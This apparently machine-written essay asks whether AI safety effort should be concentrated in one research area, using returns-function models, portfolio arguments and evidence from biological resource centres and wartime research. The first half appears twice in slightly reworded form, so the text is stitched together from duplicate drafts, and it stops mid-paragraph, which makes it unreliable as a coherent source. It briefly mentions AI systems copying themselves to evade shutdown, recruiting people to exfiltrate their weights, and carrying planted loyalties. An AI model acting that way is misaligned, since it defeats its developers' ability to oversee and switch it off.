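# Increasing returns within a research area as a case for concentrating AI safety effort

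## The argument for concentrating safety effort and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Part of the field deals with catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, or a future in which most people permanently lose any say over how the world runs. A *route* is any of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe. A *research area* is a body of work with its own methods, tools and specialists, aimed at one route or part of one. *Effort* means people, money and computing power, counted in one unit. Effort is limited, so funders and researchers must decide how much each area should get.

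Four routes come up repeatedly. In misalignment, an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. For instance, a system that runs a company's servers might copy itself to machines outside the company so that nobody can switch it off. *Alignment* is research aimed at making systems pursue the goals that developers and users intend. In misuse, people deliberately use a system to cause harm, as when a terrorist group uses a chatbot to help design a virus. In a seizure of power, a few people use AI to take control of a state. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how the leaders of an AI company could secretly make military systems loyal to themselves and later use them in a coup. Structural risks have no single culprit. For example, two companies racing to release a system might each skip tests that they would have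 run without a rival.

Nobody has settled how to divide risks into routes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people at most intellectual work), sorts risks by what drives them: misuse, where the user is the adversary; misalignment, where the AI system is the adversary; mistakes, which come from the complexity of the world; and structural risks, which come from incentives and culture. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has three classes and puts the concentration of power under "systemic risks". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects lists with three, four and six classes. Most real cases would be mixtures. DeepMind's example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that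 make up a trained model. The boundaries matter here because a route can look neglected on one list and well covered on another.

One instinct about how to divide effort is to guard every route to harm. In its strict form, it treats safety as a *weakest link*: if the routes have protection s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, overall safety is min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), the level of the least protected route. A dyke works this way, because the sea comes in over its lowest stretch however high the rest is. This instinct leads to *balance*, a division of effort that leaves no route far behind the rest. The opposite instinct is to do one thing well, which leads to *concentration*, putting most effort into one area. Ten people who each work alone on a different subject have no colleagues to check their results and no shared code. If they all worked on one subject, they would have both, and they might get further together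 than they would separately.

Written out in full, the argument for concentration has five premises:

1. Returns within a research area increase over some range of effort.
2. Present effort is still inside that range.
3. Progress on one route counts even if people neglect the others.
4. Funders and researchers can identify the right area to build up.
5. Other actors, such as AI companies and governments, will not supply what is missing there anyway.

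The first premise is the easiest to accept, since few people doubt that a field with only one researcher works badly. It is much harder to accept that today's fields are still too small to work well, or that a large advance on one route makes the world safer while the others stay open.

### The shape of returns

A returns function gives the progress R(x) that an area makes with effort x. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* uses the term for the relation between an organisation's funding and its expected impact, and states the usual assumption that impact rises with funding but each further dollar adds slightly less than the one before. Such a function is *concave*, meaning that it has diminishing returns. In a common version, progress grows with the logarithm of effort, R(x) = c ln x, where c is a constant. The next unit of effort then adds about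 c/x, so it adds ten times as much in an area with a tenth of the effort. Much of the advice to look for neglected problems relies on this model and may be wrong where the returns function has a different shape.

Under *increasing returns*, each further unit of effort adds more progress than the one before. The simplest formula is R(x) = x^α with α above 1, where x is effort and R(x) is the resulting progress. The marginal return, or the rate at which extra effort adds progress, is then αx^(α−1), which grows with x. Because this rate is low when x is small, some problems with increasing returns are too neglected to be a good place for one more person.

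A *setup cost*, by contrast, is the effort F that must go into an area once before it produces any useful result. An example is the months a team spends building test software. The formula is R(x) = max(0, x − F). People easily confuse the two cases because the average return, progress divided by effort, rises in both. The table uses α = 1.5 and F = 3.

| Effort x | x^1.5: total | average | marginal | max(0, x − 3): total | average | marginal |
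|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 16 | 64 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 25 | 125 | 5 | 7.5 | 22 | 0.88 | 1 |

With a setup effort of F, average progress per unit of effort more than triples between 4 and 25 units. An economist would call this a falling average cost per unit of progress. Once the setup is done, each new researcher adds as much as the last, so the average rises only because the setup effort is spread over more people.

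This difference matters a good deal when dividing a budget B. If B is split evenly between two areas that both follow x^α, total progress is 2(B/2)^α, which is 2^(1−α) times what B would produce in a single area. With α at 1.5 that is 71%, whether B is ten people or ten thousand. With setup costs, the split loses only F. At F = 3, 12 units yield 9 in one area and 6 in two, while 1,000 units yield 997 and 994. If both areas are already set up, moving a researcher from one to the other gains nothing. A setup cost is therefore a reason not to open a new area on a small budget, but not a reason to take researchers from an area that is already running.

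A similar consideration appears in DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which focuses on misuse and misalignment. One reason it gives for treating structural risks differently is that each often needs its own approach. In the terms above, F is needed again for each such risk.

The formula x^α cannot hold at every level of effort, because it grows without limit and an area can do no more than solve its problem. *S-shaped returns* increase at first and diminish later. One example is R(x) = x²/(x² + k²), where 1 stands for a solved problem and k is the effort needed to get halfway. Its marginal return peaks at k/√3, or about 0.58k, but its average return keeps rising until k. Between those two points, each new researcher adds less than the last, but a bigger team still achieves more per person. The claim that effort is "still in the range of increasing returns" is therefore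 ambiguous, because it could refer to either the marginal or the average return. The marginal return is the one needed to decide where the next researcher should go, while the average return is the better guide to how many areas a fixed budget can support.

If two identical areas follow this curve, putting all effort into one beats an even split when the total is below √2·k, about 1.41k. Above that, the even split is better. If k is 100 researchers, a community of 120 should pick one area and a community of 200 should staff both. Only the headcount differs between these cases, so the argument depends heavily on the premise about present effort.

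Alignment may have an especially sharp version of this curve. Perhaps only a mature alignment method reduces the risk much, because a system capable enough to be dangerous would get round a half-finished one. Progress would then be zero below some level of effort M and complete once effort reaches M, so two half-funded approaches would achieve nothing where one fully funded approach would have worked. Nobody knows M, but if we assign a probability to each value it might have, expected progress at effort x is the probability that M is no larger than x. If those probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall, this curve is also S-shaped, and it is steepest at the value of M that seems most likely.

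Researchers disagree about whether alignment has passed that peak. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expects current strategies to be enough. The article, however, argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. If Garriga-Alonso is right, further alignment work will add little, and the argument for concentrating effort there fails, however much earlier work added.

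Curves that start flat also break the rule of giving each unit of effort to the area where it yields the most, which works well under diminishing returns. Suppose x units of effort yield 4√x in area A, while area B yields nothing for its first 4 units and 2 for each unit after that. A donor with 16 units who follows the rule puts them all into A, because B's first unit yields nothing, and achieves progress of 16. Putting 1 unit into A and 15 into B would have yielded 26. A donor with only 2 units cannot get B past its first 4 units alone. Several small donors could do so together, but each has a reason to back B only if enough of the others do. Concentration therefore requires coordination that is mostly unnecessary in a field with diminishing returns.

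### Reasons to concentrate that do not need increasing returns

It can be right to concentrate effort in one area even if returns there diminish from the first unit. The most common reason is that the stakes are unequal. Suppose one route to catastrophe carries a 40% risk and another carries 5%, and each unit of effort on a route multiplies its remaining risk by 1/e, about 0.37. The first unit on the larger risk removes 25 percentage points. The second removes only 9, a steep fall in returns, but that is still more than the 3 points the first unit on the smaller risk would remove.

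After x units of effort on the larger risk, the remaining risk is 0.40e^(−x). With this formula, the marginal return equals the remaining risk, so effort should go to whichever route is currently more dangerous. All effort should therefore go to the larger risk until 0.40e^(−x) = 0.05, which happens at x = ln 8, or about 2.1 units. Any further effort should be split equally between the two routes. With 3 units, the best division is 2.54 on the larger risk and 0.46 on the smaller, which leaves a combined risk (the sum of the two) of 6.3%. Putting all 3 on the larger risk leaves 7.0%, and an even split leaves 10.0%.

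A strict weakest-link view recommends the same division, since the route with the most remaining risk is also the least protected one. So here the two instincts do not even conflict. Guarding every route means starting with the one that stands widest open, and for a while that looks just like concentration. (The agreement depends on effort working equally fast on both routes. If the smaller risk were much easier to reduce, the two views would part.)

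One way to tell which argument someone is relying on is to ask whether they would still concentrate effort if the routes were equally dangerous. Someone relying on increasing returns would, and would just have to pick a route, while someone relying only on unequal stakes would not. Opinions about the stakes can also change quickly. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, assuming no further progress in alignment. If the larger risk in the example fell from 40% to 5%, the reason to put the first two units there would be gone, but an argument from the shape of the returns curve would still hold.

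DeepMind also chose its plan's focus partly because it considers severe harm much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

Comparative advantage is another reason for an individual to specialise, separate from increasing returns. A researcher who is far better at interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, than at anything else should probably work on it whatever the returns curve looks like. This is not a reason to concentrate the whole field's effort, because a field full of specialists can still be balanced across research areas.

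### Picking the right area

Spreading safety effort across research areas is better than concentrating it only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. Whether it does depends on the returns curves and on what people learn along the way. Opponents of concentration often argue by analogy with finance, where an investor who puts everything into the favourite loses everything if it fails. This analogy is weaker than it sounds, because investors diversify to reduce variance and will accept a lower expected return to do so. A catastrophe either happens or does not, so spreading effort cannot secure a steadier middle outcome.

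In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argues that because nobody knows how advanced systems will work, different teams should work under different assumptions. Teams might differ on whether future systems will resemble present ones, whether they will be single trained networks or assemblies of many separate parts, and whether researchers will define a concept such as "low impact" explicitly or have the system learn it from human feedback. She considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps to cover the reasonable assumptions, and she defends the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. Her criterion favors researchers whose approach differs from everyone else's, whereas under increasing returns a newcomer contributes most where many others already work.

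Not knowing which approach is sound is a weaker objection to concentration than it may seem, at least while returns increase. Suppose exactly one of n approaches is sound, and each is equally likely to be that one. Splitting B units of effort evenly puts B/n units on the sound approach and achieves (B/n)^α. Putting all B units on an approach chosen at random achieves B^α with probability 1/n, so its expected progress is B^α/n. This is more than the even split achieves when α is above 1, and less when α is below 1. For two approaches and α = 1.5, the random choice gives an expected 0.50 of B^α and the split gives 0.35.

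This calculation leaves out learning. A little work on each approach can show which one should get the rest of the budget, and a community that has already put everything into one approach misses that information. I expect this to be the strongest argument for a portfolio in a young field.

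## The argument for concentrating safety effort and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Part of the field deals with catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, or a future in which most people permanently lose any say over how the world runs. AI could lead to catastrophe in more than one way, and each way is called a *route*. A *research area* is a body of work with its own methods, tools and specialists, aimed at one route or part of one. *Effort* means people, money and computing power, measured in a common unit. Effort is limited, so funders and researchers have to decide how much each area should get.

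Four routes come up often. In misalignment, an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. For instance, a system that runs a company's servers might copy itself to machines outside the company so that nobody can switch it off. *Alignment* is the research that tries to make systems pursue the intended goals. In misuse, people deliberately use a system to cause harm, as when a terrorist group gets a chatbot's help in designing a virus. In a seizure of power, a few people use AI to take control of a state. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how the leaders of an AI company could give military systems a secret loyalty to themselves and later use them in a coup. Structural risks have no single culprit. For example, two companies racing to release a system might each drop tests that they would have run without a rival.

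Researchers have not agreed on where one route ends and the next begins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people at most intellectual work), sorts risks by what drives them: an adversarial user (misuse), an adversarial AI system (misalignment), the complexity of the world (mistakes), or incentives and culture (structural risks). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has three classes and puts the concentration of power under "systemic risks". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects lists of three, four and six classes. Most real cases would be mixtures. In an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a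 trained model. The boundaries matter here because a route can look neglected on one list and well covered on another.

There are two opposed instincts about how to divide safety effort. One is to guard every route to harm, which leads to *balance*, a division of effort that leaves no route far behind the rest. In its strict form, this instinct treats safety as a *weakest link*: if the routes have protection s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, overall safety is min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), the level of the least protected route. A dyke works this way, because the sea comes in over its lowest stretch however high the rest is. The other instinct is to do one thing well, which leads to *concentration*, putting most effort into one area. Ten people who each work alone on a different subject have no colleagues to check their results and no shared code. If they all work on one subject, they can check each other's results and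 share code, and they may make more progress together than they would have made apart.

In full, the argument for concentration has five premises:

1. Returns within a research area increase over some range of effort.
2. Present effort is still inside that range.
3. Progress on one route counts even if people neglect the others.
4. Funders and researchers can identify the right area to build up.
5. Other actors, such as AI companies and governments, will not supply what is missing there anyway.

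The first premise is the easiest to accept, since few people doubt that a field with only one researcher works badly. It is a much bigger step to claim that today's fields are still in that condition, or that a large advance on one route makes the world safer while the others stay open.

### The shape of returns

A returns function gives the progress R(x) that an area makes with effort x. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* uses the term for the relation between an organisation's funding and its expected impact, and states the usual assumption that impact rises with funding but each further dollar adds slightly less than the one before. Such a function is *concave* and has diminishing returns. A common version lets progress grow with the logarithm of effort, R(x) = c ln x. The next unit of effort then adds about c/x, so an area with a tenth of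 the effort gains ten times as much progress from the next unit. Much of the advice to look for neglected problems depends on the curve having this shape.

Under *increasing returns*, each further unit of effort adds more progress than the one before. The simplest formula is R(x) = x^α with α above 1, where x is effort and R(x) is the resulting progress. The marginal return, or the rate at which extra effort adds progress, is then αx^(α−1), which grows with x. Some problems with increasing returns are therefore too neglected to be a good place for one more person.

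A *setup cost*, by contrast, is an amount of effort F that an area needs once, before it produces any useful result. An example is the months a team spends building test software. The formula is R(x) = max(0, x − F). The two cases are easy to confuse because the average return, progress divided by effort, rises in both. The table uses α = 1.5 and F = 3.

| Effort x | x^1.5: total | average | marginal | max(0, x − 3): total | average | marginal |
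|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 16 | 64 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 25 | 125 | 5 | 7.5 | 22 | 0.88 | 1 |

With a setup cost, the average more than triples between 4 and 25 units. (An economist would call this a falling average cost per unit of progress.) But once the area has met the setup cost F, each new researcher adds as much as the last. The average rises only because F is spread over more people.

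This difference matters when dividing a budget B. Splitting B evenly between two areas that both follow x^α yields total progress of 2(B/2)^α, which is 2^(1−α) times what a single area would have made with the whole budget. At α = 1.5 that is 71%, whatever the size of B. With setup costs, the split loses only F. At F = 3, 12 units yield 9 in one area and 6 across two, while 1,000 units yield 997 and 994. Once both areas are set up, moving a researcher from one to the other gains nothing. A setup cost is therefore a reason not to open a new area on a small budget, but it doesn't justify moving people out of an area that is already running.

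*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which focuses on misuse and misalignment, raises a similar consideration. One reason it gives for treating structural risks differently is that each often needs its own approach. This means that F recurs for every such risk.

The formula x^α cannot hold indefinitely, because the most an area can achieve is to solve its problem. *S-shaped returns* increase at first and diminish later. One such curve is R(x) = x²/(x² + k²), where 1 stands for a solved problem and k is the effort needed to get halfway there. Its marginal return peaks at k/√3, or about 0.58k, but its average return keeps rising until k. Between those two points, each new researcher adds less than the previous one, but a larger team still achieves more per person. The claim that effort is "still in the range of increasing returns" is therefore ambiguous, since it could refer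 to marginal or average returns. The marginal return is needed to decide where the next researcher should go, while the average is the better guide to how many areas a fixed budget can support.

If two identical areas follow this curve, putting all effort into one is better than an even split when the total is below √2·k, about 1.41k, and worse when it is above. If k is 100 researchers, a community of 120 should pick one area and a community of 200 should staff both. Only the headcount differs between the two cases, so the argument depends heavily on the premise about present effort.

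Alignment may have an especially sharp version of this curve. Perhaps only a mature alignment method reduces the risk much, because a system capable enough to be dangerous would get round a half-finished one. Progress would then be zero up to some effort M and complete beyond it, so two half-funded approaches would achieve nothing where one fully funded approach would have worked. Nobody knows M, but if we assign a probability to each possible value, expected progress at effort x is the probability that M is no larger than x. If those probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall, this curve is also S-shaped, and it is steepest at the value of M that seems most likely.

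Researchers disagree about which side of that peak alignment research is on. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expects current strategies to be enough. The article disagrees and describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved. If Garriga-Alonso is right, further alignment work is on the flat top of the curve, and the argument for concentrating effort on alignment fails however steep the curve was earlier.

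Curves that start flat also undermine a rule that works well under diminishing returns, which is to give each unit of effort to the area where it yields the most. Suppose area A yields 4√x, and area B yields nothing for its first 4 units and 2 for every unit after that. A donor with 16 units who follows the rule gives them all to A, because B's first unit yields nothing, and achieves progress of 16. Giving 1 unit to A and 15 to B would have yielded 26. A donor with only 2 units cannot get B past its first 4 units alone. Several small donors could do so together, but each has a reason to fund B only if enough of the others do. Concentrating effort therefore requires coordination that is mostly unnecessary in a field with diminishing returns.

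### Reasons to concentrate that do not need increasing returns

Concentrating effort in one area can be right even if returns there diminish from the first unit, because some areas have more at stake than others. Suppose one route carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and another 5%, and each unit of effort on a route multiplies its remaining risk by 1/e, about 0.37. The first unit on the larger risk removes 25 percentage points and the second removes 9, which is still more than the 3 points that the first unit on the smaller risk would remove.

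After x units of effort, the larger risk falls to 0.40e^(−x). With this formula the marginal return equals the remaining risk, so effort should go to whichever route is currently more dangerous. All of it should go to the larger risk until 0.40e^(−x) = 0.05, at x = ln 8, or about 2.1 units. Any further effort should be split equally between the two routes. With 3 units, the best division is 2.54 and 0.46, which leaves a combined risk of 6.3% (the sum of the two). Putting all 3 on the larger risk leaves 7.0%, and an even split leaves 10.0%.

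A strict weakest-link view recommends the same division, since the route with the most remaining risk is also the least protected one. So here the two instincts do not even conflict. Guarding every route means starting with the one that stands widest open, and for a while that looks just like concentration. (The agreement depends on effort working equally fast on both routes. If the smaller risk were much easier to reduce, the two views would part.)

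To tell which argument someone is relying on, one can ask whether they would still concentrate effort if the routes were equally dangerous. Someone relying on increasing returns would, though they would have to pick a route, while someone relying only on unequal stakes would not. Estimates of the stakes can also change quickly. In January 2026, according to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. If the larger risk in the example fell from 40% to 5%, there would no longer be a reason to put the first two units there, but an argument from the shape of the returns curve would be unaffected.

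Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also focuses on misuse and misalignment partly because of the stakes, since it judges severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely.

Comparative advantage is another reason to specialise, separate from increasing returns. A researcher who is far better at interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, than at anything else should probably work on it whatever the shape of the returns curve. But this is a reason for individuals to specialise, not for the field to concentrate on one area, because a field full of specialists can still be balanced across areas.

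### Picking the right area

The aim of safety work is to make a catastrophe less probable, so spreading effort is better than concentrating it only if spreading lowers that probability more. Whether it does depends on the returns curves and on what people learn along the way. Opponents of concentration often argue from finance that an investor who puts everything into the favourite loses everything when the favourite fails. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because investors diversify to reduce variance and will accept a lower expected return to do so. A catastrophe either happens or does not, so spreading effort cannot produce a steadier outcome in between.

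Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argues for spreading safety effort because nobody knows how advanced systems will work. She wants different teams to work under different assumptions about whether future systems will resemble present ones, whether they will be single trained networks or assemblies of many separate parts, and whether researchers will define a concept such as "low impact" explicitly or have the system learn it from human feedback. She considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps to cover the reasonable assumptions, and she defends the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on this ground, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. By her criterion, a researcher contributes more by working differently from others, whereas under increasing returns a newcomer contributes most by joining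 an area where many others already work.

When returns are increasing, not knowing which approach is sound is a weaker objection to concentrating effort than one might expect. Suppose exactly one of n approaches is sound, and each is equally likely to be the one. Splitting B units of effort evenly puts B/n units on the sound approach and yields progress of (B/n)^α. Putting all B units on an approach chosen at random yields B^α with probability 1/n, so the expected progress is B^α/n, which is larger than (B/n)^α when α is above 1. For two approaches and α = 1.5, the expected progress is 0.50 of B^α from the random choice and 0.35 from the split. When α is below 1, the split yields more expected progress.

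This calculation leaves out learning. A little work on each approach can show which one should get the rest of the budget, but a community can't learn this if it has already put everything into one approach. In a young field, this is probably the best argument for spreading effort across approaches.

Advocates of diversification cite reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, as a cautionary example. They say the early safety community put a very large share of its effort there because the method looked like the most likely path to AGI, while the wider field was focusing more on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. As a result, safety work on deep learning started later than it could have. But developers now regularly use reinforcement learning to train language models, so it is still unclear whether the early focus on it was a mistake.

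Krakovna's portfolio consists of approaches within safety research, and further argument is needed to extend it to routes. One success may be enough when several approaches aim at the same route, but separate routes may each need their own. The same distinction arises in OscarD's (2025) *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, which examines the practice of spreading resources over several layers of protection. OscarD grants that returns may increase at small scales, so a funder with one full-time researcher may do best to assign that person to a single layer. Intelligent attackers are a further reason to concentrate, because a capable enough attacker can find the holes in any number of weak layers with little extra effort. But independent threats may need separate defences. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA does not protect against a virus that jumps from animals to people.

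### Whether the other routes can wait

Even if alignment research produced a method for making any AI system do what its developer intends, competition could push developers to release systems without applying it properly, because any developer who slowed down would lose ground to the rest. Whoever controlled the best systems might gain lasting military and political dominance. Once AI produced nearly all wealth, most people would have no labour to withhold, and so little leverage over how governments and companies treated them.

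Alignment here means that a system does what its developer intends, so an aligned system could help a few people dominate the rest. A system that served humanity as a whole would refuse, but that is a different meaning of alignment, and a developer who has learned to build the first kind of system may not want to build the second.

Progress on one route could make another more dangerous. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the dilemma for AGI: a misaligned system might disempower humanity, while an aligned one does what people want, including people who want to do harm. It finds that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. If that is right, concentrating on alignment increases the risk from misuse.

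Progress on one route can also help with another. 80,000 Hours's list of promising measures against a seizure of power includes alignment audits, which look for hidden goals in a trained system, and better information security inside AI companies. An audit good enough to find a goal that arose by accident might also find a loyalty that somebody planted. So the premise that progress on one route counts by itself may hold for some pairs of routes but not others, and even for one pair it can depend on the technique.

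The premise about other actors depends partly on how many people already work in each area. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), written for 80,000 Hours, estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, working on the risk of someone seizing power with AI's help, and fewer still who do it full time. These rough counts put that area at roughly a hundredth of the whole. Alignment differs because AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for some of it, since customers want systems that follow instructions. A charitable funder who concentrates on alignment work that companies would have paid for anyway adds little, even if returns increase steeply.

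80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems, but advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now and not to work on it directly, because thinking about it is at an early stage and badly executed plans could backfire. Someone who took increasing returns seriously might draw a different conclusion from the small number of people in the area. If a field of a few dozen people is still short of the minimum effort it needs to produce results, thirty recruits who arrive together might achieve a great deal even though one more would achieve almost nothing.

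## Fixed costs, shared tools and accumulated results

Thirty recruits can succeed where one would fail partly because a new area needs groundwork that takes about as much effort for one researcher as for thirty. Suppose a researcher is the first to study whether AI systems hide their abilities during tests. She must decide what counts as hiding an ability, collect test cases, write software to run them, and persuade a funder that the problem is real. Nobody can train her, so she learns from her own mistakes. A researcher who joins two years later can use her definition, test cases and software, and ask her for advice. Even if he is no more able than she is, he will probably achieve more in his first year than she did in hers.

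### Causes that are too neglected

Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, applied this reasoning to animal welfare. He had researched baitfish, fish stocking, and the rodents fed to pet snakes. At first he thought it an advantage that almost nobody worked on these problems, but he later saw it as a disadvantage too. A newcomer would have to build up knowledge from scratch, probably start an organisation staffed by beginners, and interest donors in a problem they had never heard of. Someone who wants to support suicide hotlines avoids these difficulties, because existing organisations know how to run them and can teach others.

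Šimčikas concluded that people should avoid opening too many causes with high setup costs and should look for gaps in existing ones. He considered this a minor argument and noted that the value of finding out how promising a new cause is can outweigh it. He also concluded that a cause in which a newcomer can't see any way to make an immediate difference may still be a good one once somebody has covered the setup costs.

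Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, had already questioned the advice to favour neglected causes. People use "neglected" to mean either that good opportunities remain or that few people or dollars are going into a cause. The number of people or dollars is easier to measure, but it matters only as a guide to the remaining opportunities, and using it that way requires knowing the scale and shape of the returns curve. Oesterheld thinks many interventions have increasing returns at first, because people are still learning what works and only a larger group can specialise. He guesses that in most causes the first $10,000 goes into setting priorities, organising, and projects that later turn out to be poor choices.

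Existing areas of AI safety received their first $10,000 long ago, so the example hardly applies to them. But the learning phase can last much longer in some fields. Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, says alternative proteins (plant-based and cultivated meat) are still in that phase, even though advocates have helped secure over $2 billion of public funding for them. So an area's past funding does not show whether it still has increasing returns.

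A firm with increasing returns can grow out of this phase by itself. Expanding lowers its costs, so it can undercut its competitors and keep growing until its returns stop increasing or it has taken over the whole market. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?*, a post on the same forum, points out that this mechanism is much weaker for charities and research areas. A research institute would have to discover that its returns were increasing and then convince donors to pay for the expansion, and both are hard. An area could therefore stay too small for years without anyone making an obvious mistake.

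The philosopher William MacAskill has made a similar argument for AI work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people who agree that war between great powers is important often don't know what they would do about it. He thought AI work might deserve priority over equally important causes partly because people had already built the infrastructure for having an impact there. Newcomers to AI safety can use what earlier spending paid for, though the spending itself is not a reason to continue. MacAskill still wanted some people to investigate other causes to find the next one to build up.

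### Setup costs, indivisible assets and momentum

Earlier researchers' work can help later researchers in several ways, which have different implications for how to divide effort. Setup work, such as defining the problem, does not make the twentieth researcher more productive than the tenth.

An *indivisible asset* is useless unless you have all of it. If an experiment needs a large computing cluster, half the cluster cannot run half the experiment. Suppose the cluster takes 100 units of effort to acquire and two groups have 60 units each. Neither can acquire it alone, but together they can, with 20 units left over. They can then take turns using it, even if one studies misalignment and the other misuse. Indivisibility is therefore a reason to acquire assets jointly, not to study the same subject. The advantage of sharing ends once the cluster is fully booked, because the next group will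 need another one.

Under *research momentum*, past results raise the productivity of the next researcher. A standard way to write this is

dA/dt = L·A^φ,

where A is the stock of results, L is the number of researchers and t is time in years. Each researcher adds A^φ to the stock per year. With φ at 0.5, that is 2 when the stock is 4 and 10 when the stock is 100. With φ at 0, each researcher adds 1 a year whatever came before. When φ is below 0, past results make the next one harder, perhaps because researchers found the easy ones first. (Economists have evidence that ideas do become harder to find in many fields.)

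For any φ other than 1, the solution with constant L is

A(t)^(1−φ) = A(0)^(1−φ) + (1−φ)·L·t.

The table uses this formula to divide 20 researcher-years between two areas that both start with a stock of 1.

| φ | All 20 in one area: the two stocks | Sum | 10 in each area: the two stocks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 121 and 1 | 122 | 36 and 36 | 72 |
| 0 | 21 and 1 | 22 | 11 and 11 | 22 |
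| −1 | 6.4 and 1 | 7.4 | 4.6 and 4.6 | 9.2 |

With φ at 0.5, concentration produces far more results in total than an even split, 122 against 72. But a φ above 0 does not by itself show that concentration is better for safety, because the total counts every result as equally useful. If safety on each route instead grows with the logarithm of its stock of results, concentration scores ln 121 + ln 1, or 4.8, while the even split scores 2 ln 36, or 7.2. Under a strict weakest link, where safety equals the smaller stock, concentration scores 1 and the even split scores 36.

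The choice of unit has already caused a disagreement about returns to research. A commenter on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argued for diminishing returns, citing evidence that the same percentage improvement takes more and more research. The post's author replied that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but that each researcher now adds 58,000 times as many transistors per year. Both descriptions can be correct. For safety research, the relevant unit is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and nobody knows how that depends on accumulated results.

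The equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which they produce results. If they partly duplicate each other's work, L should be replaced by L^λ, with λ below 1. After a fixed time, an area that started from almost nothing then has a stock of results proportional to L^(λ/(1−φ)). Returns to the number of researchers increase only if λ + φ is above 1. If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.3, the exponent is about 0.71, so returns diminish even though past results help produce new ones.

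Momentum also depends as much on how long a team works as on how large it is. In the original equation, L and t appear only as the product L·t, so ten researchers working for ten years build up the same stock as a hundred working for one. If there is plenty of time, a small team that stays with its subject can build momentum without drawing people away from other areas. The case for a large team is stronger if dangerous systems may arrive soon.

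### Evidence from biology and wartime research

In 2004 the biologist Melina Fan needed plasmids, pieces of DNA that carry individual genes, to study proteins involved in metabolism. She wrote to 20 laboratories that had them, and perhaps half replied (Scudellari, *Sharing Made Easy*). Other researchers had already made the plasmids, but that was of little use to her if they did not share them. *A Penny for your Quotes?* (Furman and Stern, 2007) makes a similar point about research in general, arguing that without affordable access to earlier knowledge, researchers must recreate it.

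Biological resource centres are meant to solve this problem. They store living materials such as cell lines, certify what they are, and supply them to other scientists. Counting the later research that uses these materials would exaggerate the centres' effect, because important discoveries are more likely to end up in a centre. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), Furman and Stern dealt with this by studying materials that moved between institutions for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. They compared the change after a move with the change over the same period where there was no move (a difference-in-differences design). They found that the centres increased the amount of later research that built on a discovery.

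The study is good evidence that shared materials help later researchers, and it supports part of the argument from accumulated results. Stern told MIT News that making materials available lowers the cost of the next generation of research and makes its results more precise. However, the study measures the effect of access, since the discovery was the same before and after the move. It does not test whether a field of 200 people achieves more per person than a field of 100, and a centre could serve ten small fields as well as one large one.

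Shared infrastructure usually costs money to maintain as well as to set up. *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* describes how difficult it is to sustain collections of living organisms over the long term. Someone has to keep the organisms alive every year, however many laboratories use them. A larger group of users can split this recurring cost, which therefore favours scale for longer than a one-off cost does.

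The Second World War provides more direct evidence on the effect of a sudden expansion. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a temporary American agency that spent over $9 billion (in 2022 dollars) on research contracts from 1940 to 1945. They collected all 2,254 contracts and linked the resulting inventions to American patent records. For each cluster, meaning one technology area in one county, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with larger and smaller shares.

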